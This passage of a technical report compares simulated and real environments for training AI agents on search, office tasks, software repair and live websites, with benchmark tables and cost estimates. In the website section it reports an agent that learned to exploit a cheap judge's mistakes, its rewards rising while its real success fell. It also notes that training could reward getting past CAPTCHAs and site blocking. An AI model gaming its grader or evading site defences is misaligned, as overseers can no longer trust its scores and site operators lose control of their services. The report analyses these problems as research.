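The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent reached 50.3 with simulated search and 45.6 with live search. The simulated search engine had instructions to keep full answers out of its result summaries, so the agent trained on it went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4. With live search, where the summaries often contained the answer, the number fell to 1.5.

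This difference in habits suggests that much of the advantage came from the incomplete summaries, which a trainer could also produce by shortening a live search engine's summaries. The questions presumably differed too, since a real search engine has no results for invented facts. The comparison covers one model over a short stretch of training. It is decent evidence that designed practice can work better than undesigned practice, but it doesn't compare a simulator with a container.

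Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, come closer to that comparison. Their method, Simia-RL, uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to imitate an environment and to judge whether the agent succeeded. They tested it on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email, which runs as real software. A 7-billion-parameter agent first learned from simulated examples. It then practised on tasks with one application, either in the simulator or in the real environment, and took tests on tasks with two or three:

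| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After training in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After training in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator did better because its feedback was more helpful. In their example, the agent tries to schedule an event, and the real environment returns a fixed failure message. The simulator instead returns the reason for the failure, an overlap with a lunch break, and the agent corrects the time. This explanation is plausible, because an agent that succeeds more often gives the training algorithm more to learn from, but the evidence for it is a single example.

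At least two other differences could explain the result. The simulator's prompt includes a reference attempt, and if that attempt solves the same task, the helpful messages may contain hints that no real calendar program could give. The simulator also awards the final score, and a language model might give credit for nearly correct work that the benchmark's checks would reject. The agent could then learn from attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. The gap is also small. The published percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks (33 out of 51 is 64.7%), which would make the simulator's lead about two tasks in one test and three in the other.

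A better test, which Li and colleagues didn't run, would keep the real software and its scoring but have a language model rewrite each error message to explain the problem. If the agent then did as well as in the simulator, the benefit would come from the explanations, and trainers could get it without using a model to predict the software's outputs. If the agent did worse, the hints or the lenient scoring would be more likely causes.

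### How accurate the simulators are

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of simulation accuracy built from 2,170 moments in real attempts by strong agents. For each moment, a simulator reads the preceding history and predicts the environment's output, and a language model compares the prediction with the real output. The larger Qwen simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100 (about three on the judge's five-point scale), just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Training as a simulator had raised its score by only 4 points, although the smaller version gained almost 9.

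The larger simulator scored 68.5 on AgentWorldBench for software engineering, 57.7 for terminals and only 37.8 for web search, where the correct output depends on pages that keep changing. Yet training on fictional search produced the biggest gain in the team's experiments. A fictional world has no real pages to match, and a database sets its important facts, so the weakness that lowers the web search score barely affects this kind of training. This supports the view behind DreamGym that experience can be useful without being realistic. It also means that AgentWorldBench scores are a poor guide to which simulators are good to train in.

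The benchmark also makes the simulators look better than they would in training, because each prediction starts from a real history and earlier mistakes can't accumulate. It doesn't directly test whether the simulator has kept track of changes that the agent can't yet see.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, test those hidden changes with 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments. For each call, the model receives the complete current state and the source code of the tool. It has to predict both the reply to the agent and every change to the stored data. A program then compares the predicted state with the result of actually running the tool. Seven leading models gave these results:

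| Changes to the stored data | Tool calls | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Accuracy rises again slightly in the last row because some of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Across all calls that changed something, the models were right 10 to 23% of the time, or 19 to 25% with reasoning on.

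Many of the errors would be invisible to an agent. One tool checks a one-time password and makes five changes, including counting the attempt and marking the password as used. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none got all five changes right. If a simulator fails to mark a password as used, the agent may later reuse it successfully and learn that this works. For four of the models, the reply was fully correct in at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes.

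Exact matching is a harsh standard, though. In the password example, Qwen3.5-397B found all five changes and failed only because its guess at the time of day was 34 seconds off. On calls that make three or more changes, 23 to 28% of failures involve times or other values that are set only when the program runs. Counting all of those failures as correct would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on these calls from 19% to about 42%, so most of its predictions would still be wrong.

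The test also supplies the tool's source code, which likely makes the hidden changes easier to predict. A trainer who has that code can run the tool instead of simulating it, so simulators are most useful when the code is unavailable.

Specialized training helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 6,200 examples from other environments. It got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. It did better on calls with one to four changes but got only 2% right on calls with five.

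Results are far better in simple environments with plenty of training data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li and colleagues, describes a study that trained language models to simulate five text environments, using 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts by GPT-4o for each. Single predictions were about 99% accurate in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and SciWorld, which covers simple science experiments. Both are small worlds with fixed rules. The models in the EnvSimBench test, by contrast, had no training on the environments they were simulating.

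Even at 99% accuracy per turn, a 50-turn attempt would be free of errors only 61% of the time (0.99^50) if errors were independent, though many errors would do no harm. The study, *From Word to World* (2025), finds that simulators can stay coherent over long interactions and help agents learn, but that the benefits depend on how complex the environment is and whether the training data cover what agents actually do.

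### Where the simulators get their data

An awkward objection to these results is that a trainer who can collect enough data to build an accurate simulator could skip the simulator and let the agent practise in the real environment. The most accurate simulators learned from large numbers of recordings made by running the real environments. GPT-4o played the text games tens of thousands of times, and the Qwen team call their own sandboxes and servers their main source of controlled, repeatable data.

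The quantities involved make the objection stronger. At Amazon's average of 26,000 sandboxes per training run, 10 million real attempts would be enough for about 385 runs. DeepSeek's platform could host that many in under four days. (Phones and desktops need heavier virtual machines, so the true figure for Qwen's mixture would be higher.)

One argument for learned simulators is that the recordings used to train them can serve many tasks, whereas a practice attempt normally trains one agent once. Some recordings also come from work that developers were doing anyway. The Qwen team offer evidence that knowledge carries over between environments. In one experiment, they ran the final stage of a model's simulator training on terminal recordings alone. Its terminal score on AgentWorldBench rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores also rose on software engineering (from 52.0 to 63.5) and search (from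 20.2 to 32.0).

The other experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, scheduling, files and web browsing. The simulator's training data contained nothing from OpenClaw. The team used a small number of real recordings to write descriptions of 4,000 simulated environments, then trained the 35-billion-parameter agent in those environments. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two benchmarks of such tasks. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's special training made a difference.

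This is good evidence that the data can be reused, but OpenClaw tasks consist largely of files, commands, web pages and tool calls. The simulator had been trained on all of these, so the environment was a new combination of familiar parts. Also, no agent was trained in real OpenClaw environments, so the results don't show whether 4,000 simulated environments were better than a few dozen real ones would have been. Real ones could be built, because OpenClaw is open-source software that runs in a sandbox, although a trainer would need replicas of the email and calendar accounts it connects to.

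Simia takes reuse furthest. For OfficeBench, Li, Inan and colleagues turned 76 recorded attempts into 30,000 simulated ones. Agents trained on simulated attempts did about as well as agents trained on the same number of real ones, and they improved further as the simulated set grew. The extra attempts required model calls but no new environments. The survey places Simia at one end of a range and WebWorld, with its million recordings of real websites, at the other. A simulator that relies less on recordings of its target depends more on what its language model has already learned about calendars or spreadsheets.

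Recordings can also be reused without any simulator. The Qwen team trained an agent to predict what environments would return, without letting it act in them, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The agent never acted in a simulated environment during this training, so it had none to exploit.

The reuse argument matters most for systems that a trainer can't copy, such as a company's private software. Yang suggests automatically recording the inputs and outputs of such systems during normal use. But the people who use them mostly know what they are doing, so the logs would contain few of the mistakes that an untrained agent makes. A simulator trained on those logs would have to predict the results of the agent's early mistakes from little data, and the agent most needs to learn to avoid those mistakes.

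## Real and predicted execution compared in software repair

Software repair allows a cleaner comparison than office tasks or web search because the same agent can try to fix the same bug with real or predicted program output, and real tests can grade the patch either way. The most direct test is *SWE-World*, which a team from Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin published in February 2026. They report that agents trained without Docker did about as well as agents trained with it.

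### What the simulator replaces

The simulator replaces only part of the environment. The agent reads, searches and edits files in a real copy of the repository. When it runs the project's own code, the transition model generates the printed output, any error messages and the exit code that marks success or failure. When the agent submits its patch, the reward model generates a report on the final tests and a score of 0 or 1. For the date bug, the agent would open and edit the real parser file. If it then ran a short script to check the date, the transition model would generate the script's output.

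The team kept file operations real because they take almost no computing power and because a model might invent files that don't exist. This also avoids some of the errors in hidden state that EnvSimBench found, since the source code is always exactly as the agent left it. But the transition model returns only text and an exit code, so if the agent's script should have written a file, this design doesn't create it.

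The paper calls the file-and-terminal part a "sandbox" and uses "Docker" for a container with the project's dependencies installed, where its code can run. Its "sandbox" falls short of a real sandbox as this report has used the term, because it can't run the project.

To train the simulator, the team had two strong models attempt public bug-fixing tasks in Docker and recorded the results. They trained the transition model on about 26,000 program runs and the reward model on about 21,000 final test runs, each in versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each prediction, both models receive the bug report, the agent's changes so far and the code to be run. They also receive the reference patch, which is hidden from the agent, and a short analysis of the bug by another model that had access to that patch.

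### Solving bugs with predicted output

The team had one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, attempt the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with different sources of program output. Docker ran the final tests in every case.

| Source of program output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Docker | 68.4% |
| Trained transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt | 59.4% |
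| MiniMax-M2.1 itself, with a suitable prompt | 56.2% |
| Trained transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

The agent solved 41 fewer tasks with the best simulator than with real execution, a drop of 8.2 percentage points. The drop was 13.2 points with the 32-billion-parameter version, but the team used this version to train agents because it was cheaper to run.

The experiment lacks a condition in which the agent gets no program output at all. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. They told agents that they couldn't run Python and had them fix bugs only by reading and editing. On the same benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 80.2 to 69.5%, Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 71.3 to 56.9%, and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder's from 69.6 to 59.4%. In relative terms, these scores fell by 13 to 20%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell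 by 12% with output predicted by the larger simulator and by 19% with the smaller one.

So predicted output may be little better than none. The comparison is rough because the model versions and agent programs differ, but the simulator had seen the correct fix and should have done clearly better. One possible explanation is that a false "all tests passed" gives an agent a reason to stop, when without any program output it would have had to check its own reasoning.

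### Why the training data came out equally good

The results look quite different when the simulator produces training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a weaker model learns to imitate the recorded attempts of a stronger one. The team collected 5,700 attempts each in Docker and the simulator, using the same expert agents and prompts, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on each set separately. The model solved 6.2% of the tasks before training, 51.4% after training on the Docker attempts, and 52.2% after training on the simulated ones.

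The 0.8-point difference is only four tasks, too few to show that the simulator is better. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the same 500 tasks between three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed. Mixing simulated and Docker attempts gave 53.8%, but the mixed set was also larger, at 9,300 attempts.

Predicted output can lower an agent's benchmark score and still produce good training data. A misleading error message can make the agent fail a benchmark task, but a trainer collecting data can discard the failed attempt and keep the ones that worked. The sorting here was imperfect, since the 32-billion-parameter reward model's verdicts matched the real tests on only 75% of attempts, and about a fifth of the attempts it accepted had actually failed.

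The student model also learns to reproduce only the expert's reasoning and actions, not the simulator's output. Suppose the transition model predicts that the date script will crash on line 40 when it would actually crash on line 52. The expert opens the file, reads the surrounding code and finds the fault. The student learns to investigate errors this way, which is useful even though the predicted line number was wrong.

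This protection has limits. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the student is trained to imitate every response in a recorded attempt, so a correct final patch doesn't make up for bad steps along the way. If the expert spends ten turns looking for a nonexistent bug because of a false error message, the student learns to imitate that search too.

The scores may instead be equal because program output in this kind of data doesn't matter much. Ludwig and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 300,000 attempts by an expert that never ran the project's code, and it reached 57.5%. This shows that a model can learn a lot about fixing bugs from attempts that contain neither real nor predicted output. It doesn't show that omitting output is better than predicting it, because they used over fifty times as many attempts as the SWE-World team and a different expert.

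The low starting point probably also helped, because a model that solves 6% of tasks can learn from almost any competent demonstration, including how to use the tools. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, started from Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 59.6%. When they trained it on 16,000 attempts made without the projects' dependencies, its score fell slightly to 58.8%. Training on only the best 4,000, as ranked by a learned judge, gave 60.6%, and training on 4,000 attempts from Docker gave 60.0%. A strong model therefore needs better-chosen data, and the SWE-World comparison doesn't show whether simulated attempts would still match real ones for such a model.

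### How far the method is independent of Docker

*SWE-World* trains the agent without Docker but still needs Docker to train the simulator. Once trained, the simulator also works for repositories that nobody has put in a container, which allows a much wider choice of tasks. However, a small group that adopts the method must run two 32-billion-parameter models on GPUs throughout the agent's training, instead of containers on CPUs.

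The simulator's dependence on the reference patch is harder to remove. The prompts for both models include the patch and tell them to compare the agent's work with it. If the agent's work is functionally equivalent to the patch, the predicted result should match what the patch would produce. The simulator's predictions therefore depend partly on a known fix, which is legitimate during training because the tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. A programmer with a new bug has no reference patch to give the simulator.

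This affects the paper's highest score, which the team got by letting the trained agent make eight attempts at each task and using the reward model to choose one to submit. This raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. The team presents the method as a way to use extra computing power while an agent is working. But the paper's appendix lists the reference patch and the hidden tests among the reward model's inputs, and the prompt printed there includes both. The method for choosing among the eight attempts uses the same inputs, and the team's description of it does not mention withholding the patch or the tests.

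On that description, the agent couldn't reach 68.2% on an unsolved bug. The comparison with two earlier judges, which reached 59.4% and 59.6%, also looks unequal, because the paper describes them as scoring the record of the attempt. Anyone with the hidden tests and a working container could run the tests on all eight patches and choose one without a model.

There is a similar doubt about the 55.0% for a single attempt. The description of the evaluation mentions a Docker backend, but the results table lists the agent's environment as the file sandbox plus language models. The eight-attempt experiment, which also starts from 55.0%, used the transition model's predicted output. If the main evaluation also used predicted output, the agent was debugging with help from a model that had seen the fix.

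### Reinforcement learning from the same starting point

Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0 to 55.0% (one passage gives 54.8%) and a 4-billion-parameter agent from 25.6 to 30.0%. The team did not run the same training in Docker from the same starting model. They compare their agent with published ones, such as FrogBoss-32B at 54.6%, and call the lead significant. But the lead over FrogBoss-32B is two tasks, and the agents also differ in their data and in the programs around them.

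Zeng and colleagues ran the missing kind of comparison, but with a different method. Their agent works in a bare Linux image that contains the repository but none of its dependencies. It can run any command and get the real output, though running a test suite often produces a missing-package error. A learned judge then scores the patch. It writes two to four questions about the bug, sends helper agents to search the code for answers, and estimates whether the patch is correct. Like SWE-World's reward model, this judge is given the reference patch and was trained on patches graded by real tests. But the method has no transition model to simulate program execution.

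Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they trained one agent in Docker with real tests and another in the bare image with the judge:

| | Starting model | Docker and real tests | Bare image and learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.3% | 35.7% | 35.2% |

Zeng and colleagues correctly describe the final scores as close, but two models that start from the same point and learn little will always end up close together. The improvements differ more. Summed over the three benchmarks, the Docker agent gained 5.8 points and the other gained 3.6, about 60% as much. With improvements this small, another pair of runs could give a different ratio, though real execution came out ahead on all three benchmarks.

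The judge also saved no time. An average rollout took 2,308 seconds, and scoring the patch added from 41 seconds with the fastest method to 180 with the judge, the slowest. The judge's benefit is that it doesn't require building a container for each repository.

A learned reward can also be useful where containers are available. Tests give only a pass or a fail, so they can't distinguish a nearly correct patch from a hopeless one. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model with finer scores raised the result of reinforcement learning by 3 points over training with test results alone. According to the SWE-World team, that method still runs the agent's commands in Docker and includes real test results in the reward, so its success supports adding a model's judgement to real execution rather than replacing execution.

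### Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

A simulator's accuracy matters only if it changes what an agent does. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) study this in *Software World Models* with a different kind of prediction, which concerns damage outside the repository the agent is editing. Suppose the repaired date library now returns dates in a slightly different format. The library's own tests pass, but a billing program that expects the old format stops working. The model has to predict which dependent programs a change will break, so that the agent can adapt them first.

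To collect training data from real execution, the researchers restored a software system to a saved state, applied a change, ran the dependent programs and recorded which ones failed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on up to 360 of these records, then gave it 40 tasks in systems it hadn't seen. The score for each task starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for every program left broken, 0.05 for every program the agent adapts and 0.05 for releasing the change.

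Training raised the average score from 0.721 to 0.773, and from 0.453 to 0.613 on real open-source libraries. Learning to predict consequences therefore seems to help, but Su and colleagues note that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to show that the predictions caused the improvement.

However, more accurate predictions didn't always lead to better decisions. Su and colleagues compared their trained models with an artificial predictor, made by adding random errors to the true outcomes until it was as accurate as they were. The trained models produced better plans for which programs to adapt, but were worse at choosing the safest of several possible changes. This can happen because the effect of errors depends on where they fall. For example, a model that overestimates the damage from every change by two programs is inaccurate, but it still picks the safest change. How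 well a model chose was much more closely related to the proportion of pairs of changes it ordered correctly than to its overall accuracy (correlations of −0.93 and −0.56 with the extra damage from bad choices).

They also let the agent pay for real checks, each of which runs one dependent program to see whether it breaks. The scores below include the cost of the checks:

| Strategy | Checks cost 0.01 each | Checks cost 0.02 each |
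|---|---|---|
| Trust the predictions and check nothing | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Check only where the model is unsure | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| Check every dependent program | 0.826 | 0.780 |

At both prices, checking everything beat relying on the predictions. Su and colleagues give a formula for when a check is worth its price. With their costs and a check priced at 0.01, checking is worthwhile when the chance of breakage is between 5 and 80%. Below 5% the program is probably safe, and above 80% the agent may as well adapt it without checking. The formula is sound if the probabilities are right, but the agent that followed it ran only about one check per task, compared with nearly five when it checked everything. The model was apparently confident in many of its mistaken predictions, so the formula did not call for checking them.

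The predictions were more useful for deciding when to test the whole system at once. When the agent ran a full trial before every change, it scored 0.823 at a cost of 0.05 each time. When it ran a trial only if its predictions suggested one was worthwhile, it got the same score at an average cost of 0.01. The predictor reduced the number of real runs, but the test results still came from real execution.

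### When a simulated rollout is worth its cost

A trainer with a fixed budget wants as much improvement as possible for the money. Simulated rollouts are the better purchase when

cost of a simulated rollout < cost of a real rollout × relative learning value

The relative learning value is the improvement from one simulated rollout divided by the improvement from one real rollout. At 0.5, two simulated rollouts produce as much improvement as one real one. The cost of each kind of rollout includes running the agent's own model, so a simulated rollout that produces less improvement also wastes some of the agent's computing time.

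The experiments above give rough estimates of how useful a simulated attempt is for training compared with a real one. Simulated and real attempts were equally useful for fine-tuning once collected, but the agent solved only 55.2% of tasks with the smaller simulator, compared with 68.4% with Docker. If the same holds on training tasks, each simulated attempt is worth about 0.8 of a real one, because fewer simulated attempts succeed. Zeng and colleagues' reinforcement learning results suggest about 0.6, but their method did not simulate execution.

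The costs are less certain. SWE-World doesn't report how many tokens a simulated rollout uses, so the token counts below are assumptions, as are all the prices. Yuan and colleagues ran the agent's own model on eight GPUs, with 128 attempts at a time. If a batch takes 15 minutes, each attempt uses about 0.016 GPU-hours.

| Item | Quantity and assumed price | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | 0.016 GPU-hours at $3 | 5 cents |
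| Real sandbox | 0.24 core-hours (the DeepSeek average) at 4 cents | 1 cent |
| Predicted program runs | 15 runs of 10,000 tokens, at 20 cents per million | 3 cents |
| Predicted final tests | 20,000 tokens at the same price | 0.4 cents |

A real rollout then costs 6 cents and a simulated one 8.4 cents. For the simulator to be worth using, the agent would have to learn 1.4 times as much from a simulated rollout as from a real one, well above either estimate. Cheaper tokens would make little difference, because even with free predictions, a simulated rollout would still cost 5 cents for the agent's model, and the agent would have to learn more than 83% as much from it as from a real one.

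The cost of real execution is fairly stable. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of running sandboxes, from single containers to cloud virtual machines. For a million long rollouts, the slowest needed 1.8 times as many machine-hours as the fastest. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters. Doubling the sandbox cost to 2 cents would only lower the required learning value from 1.4 to 1.2.

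Actually running the final tests is also cheap. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), 5,997 test runs took 94 container-hours, an average of 56 seconds each, on at most four logical processors. At the assumed price, each run costs about a quarter of a cent, which is less than predicting its result.

All of this assumes that someone has already built the container. If not, the trainer must find the right versions of every dependency, get the tests to run and spread the cost of that work over the rollouts that use the result. Suppose each task serves 24 rollouts, in three passes with groups of eight. Simulation then becomes the better purchase once building the container costs more than the following amounts:

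| Relative learning value | Break-even building cost per task |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | $0.58 |
| 0.8 | $1.08 |
| 0.6 | $1.92 |

For a public task with a published container, building the environment costs almost nothing, so real execution is the better choice. For an old company codebase that has to be packaged by hand, even ten minutes of a programmer's work would cost more than these amounts. If nobody can build the project, the choice is between simulating it and spending the money on real rollouts in another repository. Simulation then makes sense only if the agent can learn something from the unbuildable repository that it can't learn from others. The trainer also can't check the simulator's predictions there, so how much the agent would learn from the simulation is a guess.

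Doing without program output is cheaper than using the transition model in these cases. Ludwig and colleagues found that attempts without execution used 40% fewer tokens, because the agent didn't write and run tests. On the assumptions above, that would cut the agent's own cost to 3 cents, and a learned judge for the final patch would add perhaps 0.4 cents. The full simulator costs about two and a half times as much per rollout, so to be worth its cost, its predicted output would have to help the agent learn about two and a half times as much from each rollout.

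Only 13,500 of Ludwig and colleagues' roughly 180,000 tasks came with a working container. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 13,000 attempts with real execution from those tasks solved 55.7% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 62.2% when it was trained on the 300,000 attempts without execution before the same real ones. The extra stage also raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual from 30.8% to 44.1%. Training without execution thus let the model learn from tasks that had no container, and real execution then added almost 5 points. They didn't test whether predicted output in the first stage would have helped further.

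## Training on live websites and simulated ones

A repository is easy to copy, so a trainer can compare real and predicted execution on a software bug. A shop's website is harder to copy because it runs on the shop's own servers, and outsiders usually have neither its code nor its database. An agent can learn to use such sites by practising on the live ones, on an executable replica, or in a learned simulator that predicts the next page.

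### What deleting the browser resets

Training on live sites still uses sandboxes. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each attempt its own browser in a separate container, with one processor core and 4 GB of memory. Deleting the container removes the browser's cookies, history and open tabs, so they can't affect the next attempt.

The rest of the environment is on the site's server. Suppose the agent has to put size 10 brown clogs in a shopping basket. The server determines which pairs are in stock and what they cost, and it logs the visit. If the agent has an account, the server may also store the basket. Deleting the browser doesn't reset any of this. On the next attempt, the agent may see a different price, or it may get a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) because earlier attempts made the browser's IP address look suspicious.

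This matters for group-based training, which needs identical starting states. Suppose five attempts do the same thing and the site blocks two of them. GRPO gives each successful attempt +0.82 and each blocked one −1.22. The five values add up to zero, so random blocking mostly wastes attempts. But if the blocking depends on the agent's behaviour, training also rewards whatever gets past the site's defences.

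A site's response may also depend on the browser's location. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The site listed dentists in Quincy, Washington, and the agent reported the nearest one without noticing the mistake. The site had probably based the location on the browser's internet address, since Quincy has several large data centres.

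### Obstacles on live sites

Blocked and broken pages are the best-documented problem. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Restricted access, CAPTCHAs or pages that didn't load caused 51 of the failures. Another 27 came from weak reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 from misreading or misclicking the page, and 9 from unclear tasks or mistaken grading.

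Those attempts used an ordinary browser. For their main results, Yang and colleagues followed earlier studies and used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable, so the agent achieved its published scores with help that an ordinary browser wouldn't give it. Training also raised the share of steps in which the agent mentioned CAPTCHAs, denied access or similar problems from 14.2% to 23.7%.

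Other teams also had trouble reaching live sites. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left out some test tasks because the sites had blocked the team's IP address or weren't available in its location. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) started with about 682,000 web addresses from text collections used to train language models, and only 15.7% passed a check that the site was reachable. Many of the others were probably dead links, so this figure doesn't measure deliberate blocking.

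There is less evidence on rate limits, which cap the number of requests a site accepts from one visitor. Xiao and colleagues give them as a reason to simulate, but don't report how much delay the limits cause. Yang and colleagues limited the rate of their own requests and ran at most 80 to 100 browsers at once, whereas a single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes.

Slow pages cause further delays. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 45 seconds for one browser request and ten minutes for a whole attempt, while an ordinary command in a container takes about a fifth of a second. To save time, their agent can send several actions together, such as clicking on a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. However, the agent then sees the page only after the last action and may miss an earlier mistake.

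Websites also change between training and testing. WebVoyager, a benchmark, was released in January 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 live sites. A later revision removed 48 tasks that had become impossible or were otherwise unsuitable, and updated others that were outdated. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by excluding tasks that would soon expire, such as those about flash sales. This makes the scores more stable, but gives the agent less practice with information that changes quickly.

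The last difficulty is grading. For a bug fix, the trainer can run tests, but it can't inspect a shop's database to see whether the agent did what it was asked. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the task, the agent's answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. A typical training run needed 43,200 of these judgements, which cost about $545 in total, or 1.3 cents each. At the prices assumed earlier, running the real tests for a bug fix costs about a quarter of a cent.

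When Yang and colleagues used a cheaper judge, Qwen3-VL-8B without special training, the agent's training rewards rose while its success rate in evaluation fell, because the agent had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training on live websites removes errors in predicted pages, but it still depends on a predicted reward.

They then trained a judge of the same size on 12,500 attempts graded by GPT-4.1. Its grades matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of new attempts, and it worked about as well as GPT-4.1 for training the agent. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts, about 27% of the attempts it accepted were labeled failures. Yang and colleagues expect it to be more accurate on their own agent's attempts, because the benchmark records actions differently and leaves out some of the feedback the judge normally receives.

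### Training on live sites anyway

Despite these obstacles, Yang and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to use live websites better than much larger models. Their tasks came from WebGym, a collection by Bai and colleagues with 292,000 task entries for agents that read screenshots. Training had two stages:

1. *Imitation.* A model with 235 billion parameters attempted the tasks, and GPT-4.1 identified the successful attempts. The small model learned from 412 of these, on 70 websites.
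2. *Reinforcement learning.* The small model attempted about 2,200 tasks on live sites, in groups of five. The trainer ignored any group in which all five attempts received the same score, which removed many groups spoiled by site failures. After 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, the model trained for 50 more rounds with a limit of 30.

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop (150 shopping tasks) |
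|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After live reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| The 235-billion-parameter model it imitated | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

The small model did better than its teacher on all three benchmarks, so imitation alone can't explain the improvement. MolmoWeb-8B, an agent trained by imitation on more than 278,000 examples, reached 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web. The small model and MolmoWeb-8B started from different models, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that live practice is too noisy to be useful.

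As part of the method, the browser program reports to the agent what each action did, such as whether a click opened a new page or had no visible effect. In a shorter version of the training, removing these messages lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 8 points. The program produces the messages by comparing the page before and after the action, so they are not predictions.

The benchmark scores also come from language-model judges. OpenAI's o4-mini graded Online-Mind2Web, and GPT-4o graded the other two. A different model graded the agent during training, so the agent couldn't directly learn to exploit errors specific to the benchmark judges. But if the training and benchmark judges tend to accept the same kind of unsupported answer, the scores could still be too high.

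The choice of tasks also limits what the results show. Yang and colleagues removed tasks on obscure or unstable websites, along with duplicates and tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. Their system can also blacklist sites that repeatedly fail to load or block automated visitors. The agent therefore had little chance to practise on the sites where live training is hardest.

In the printed examples, the agent has to find information or choose products. In the two longest, it adds clogs or a sofa to a shopping basket, and the task ends before payment. The results are good evidence for training on searches and comparisons, but they provide little evidence about purchases, messages and other actions that are hard to undo.

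A second experiment used sites that are harder for agents to navigate, with CAPTCHAs, unexpected pop-ups and slow or changing pages. Chen, Tao and colleagues at the payments company Ant International collected 1,513 tasks from the company's checks on online sellers, such as tracking parcels and looking up business registrations. In a preliminary study, reinforcement learning on the live sites raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 20.2% to 36.4% and that of another open model, Kimi-VL-A3B, from 12.2% to 20.0%.

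These tasks also have a better scoring method. Company records and human annotators supplied the correct answers, so a program can check exact values such as numbers, and a language model grades only free text. But this works only for facts that someone has already looked up and that don't change before the agent finds them.

### Simulators trained on recordings of websites

WebWorld, from the Qwen team and Zhejiang University, simulates websites with models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It predicts the next page as structured text, usually an accessibility tree, which lists a page's headings, links, buttons and other elements. To collect training data, Xiao and colleagues recorded three kinds of activity on live websites:

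- A program clicked and typed at random, producing 293,000 recordings.
- Language-model agents explored sites and chose their own goals, producing 38,000.
- Agents carried out specific tasks, producing 94,000 recordings of successful attempts.

The published total of 1.06 million also includes other data, such as pages converted to different formats and ordinary conversations.

Xiao and colleagues report that the simulator produces overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. The collection method may partly explain this. They removed steps where nothing visible happened, for example because a page failed to load, and kept only successful attempts at the specific tasks, so the training data contained few dead buttons or failed tasks. An agent that practises in the simulator may learn to assume that its clicks work, whereas live training would regularly expose it to clicks that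 fail.

Even so, simulated practice improved agents. Xiao and colleagues had an agent attempt tasks in WebWorld, kept 8,000 attempts that appeared successful and trained other models to imitate them. They tested these models on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on executable replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other websites. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 9.8% to 20.7%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 15.1% to 24.3%, a little below GPT-4o's 26.6%.

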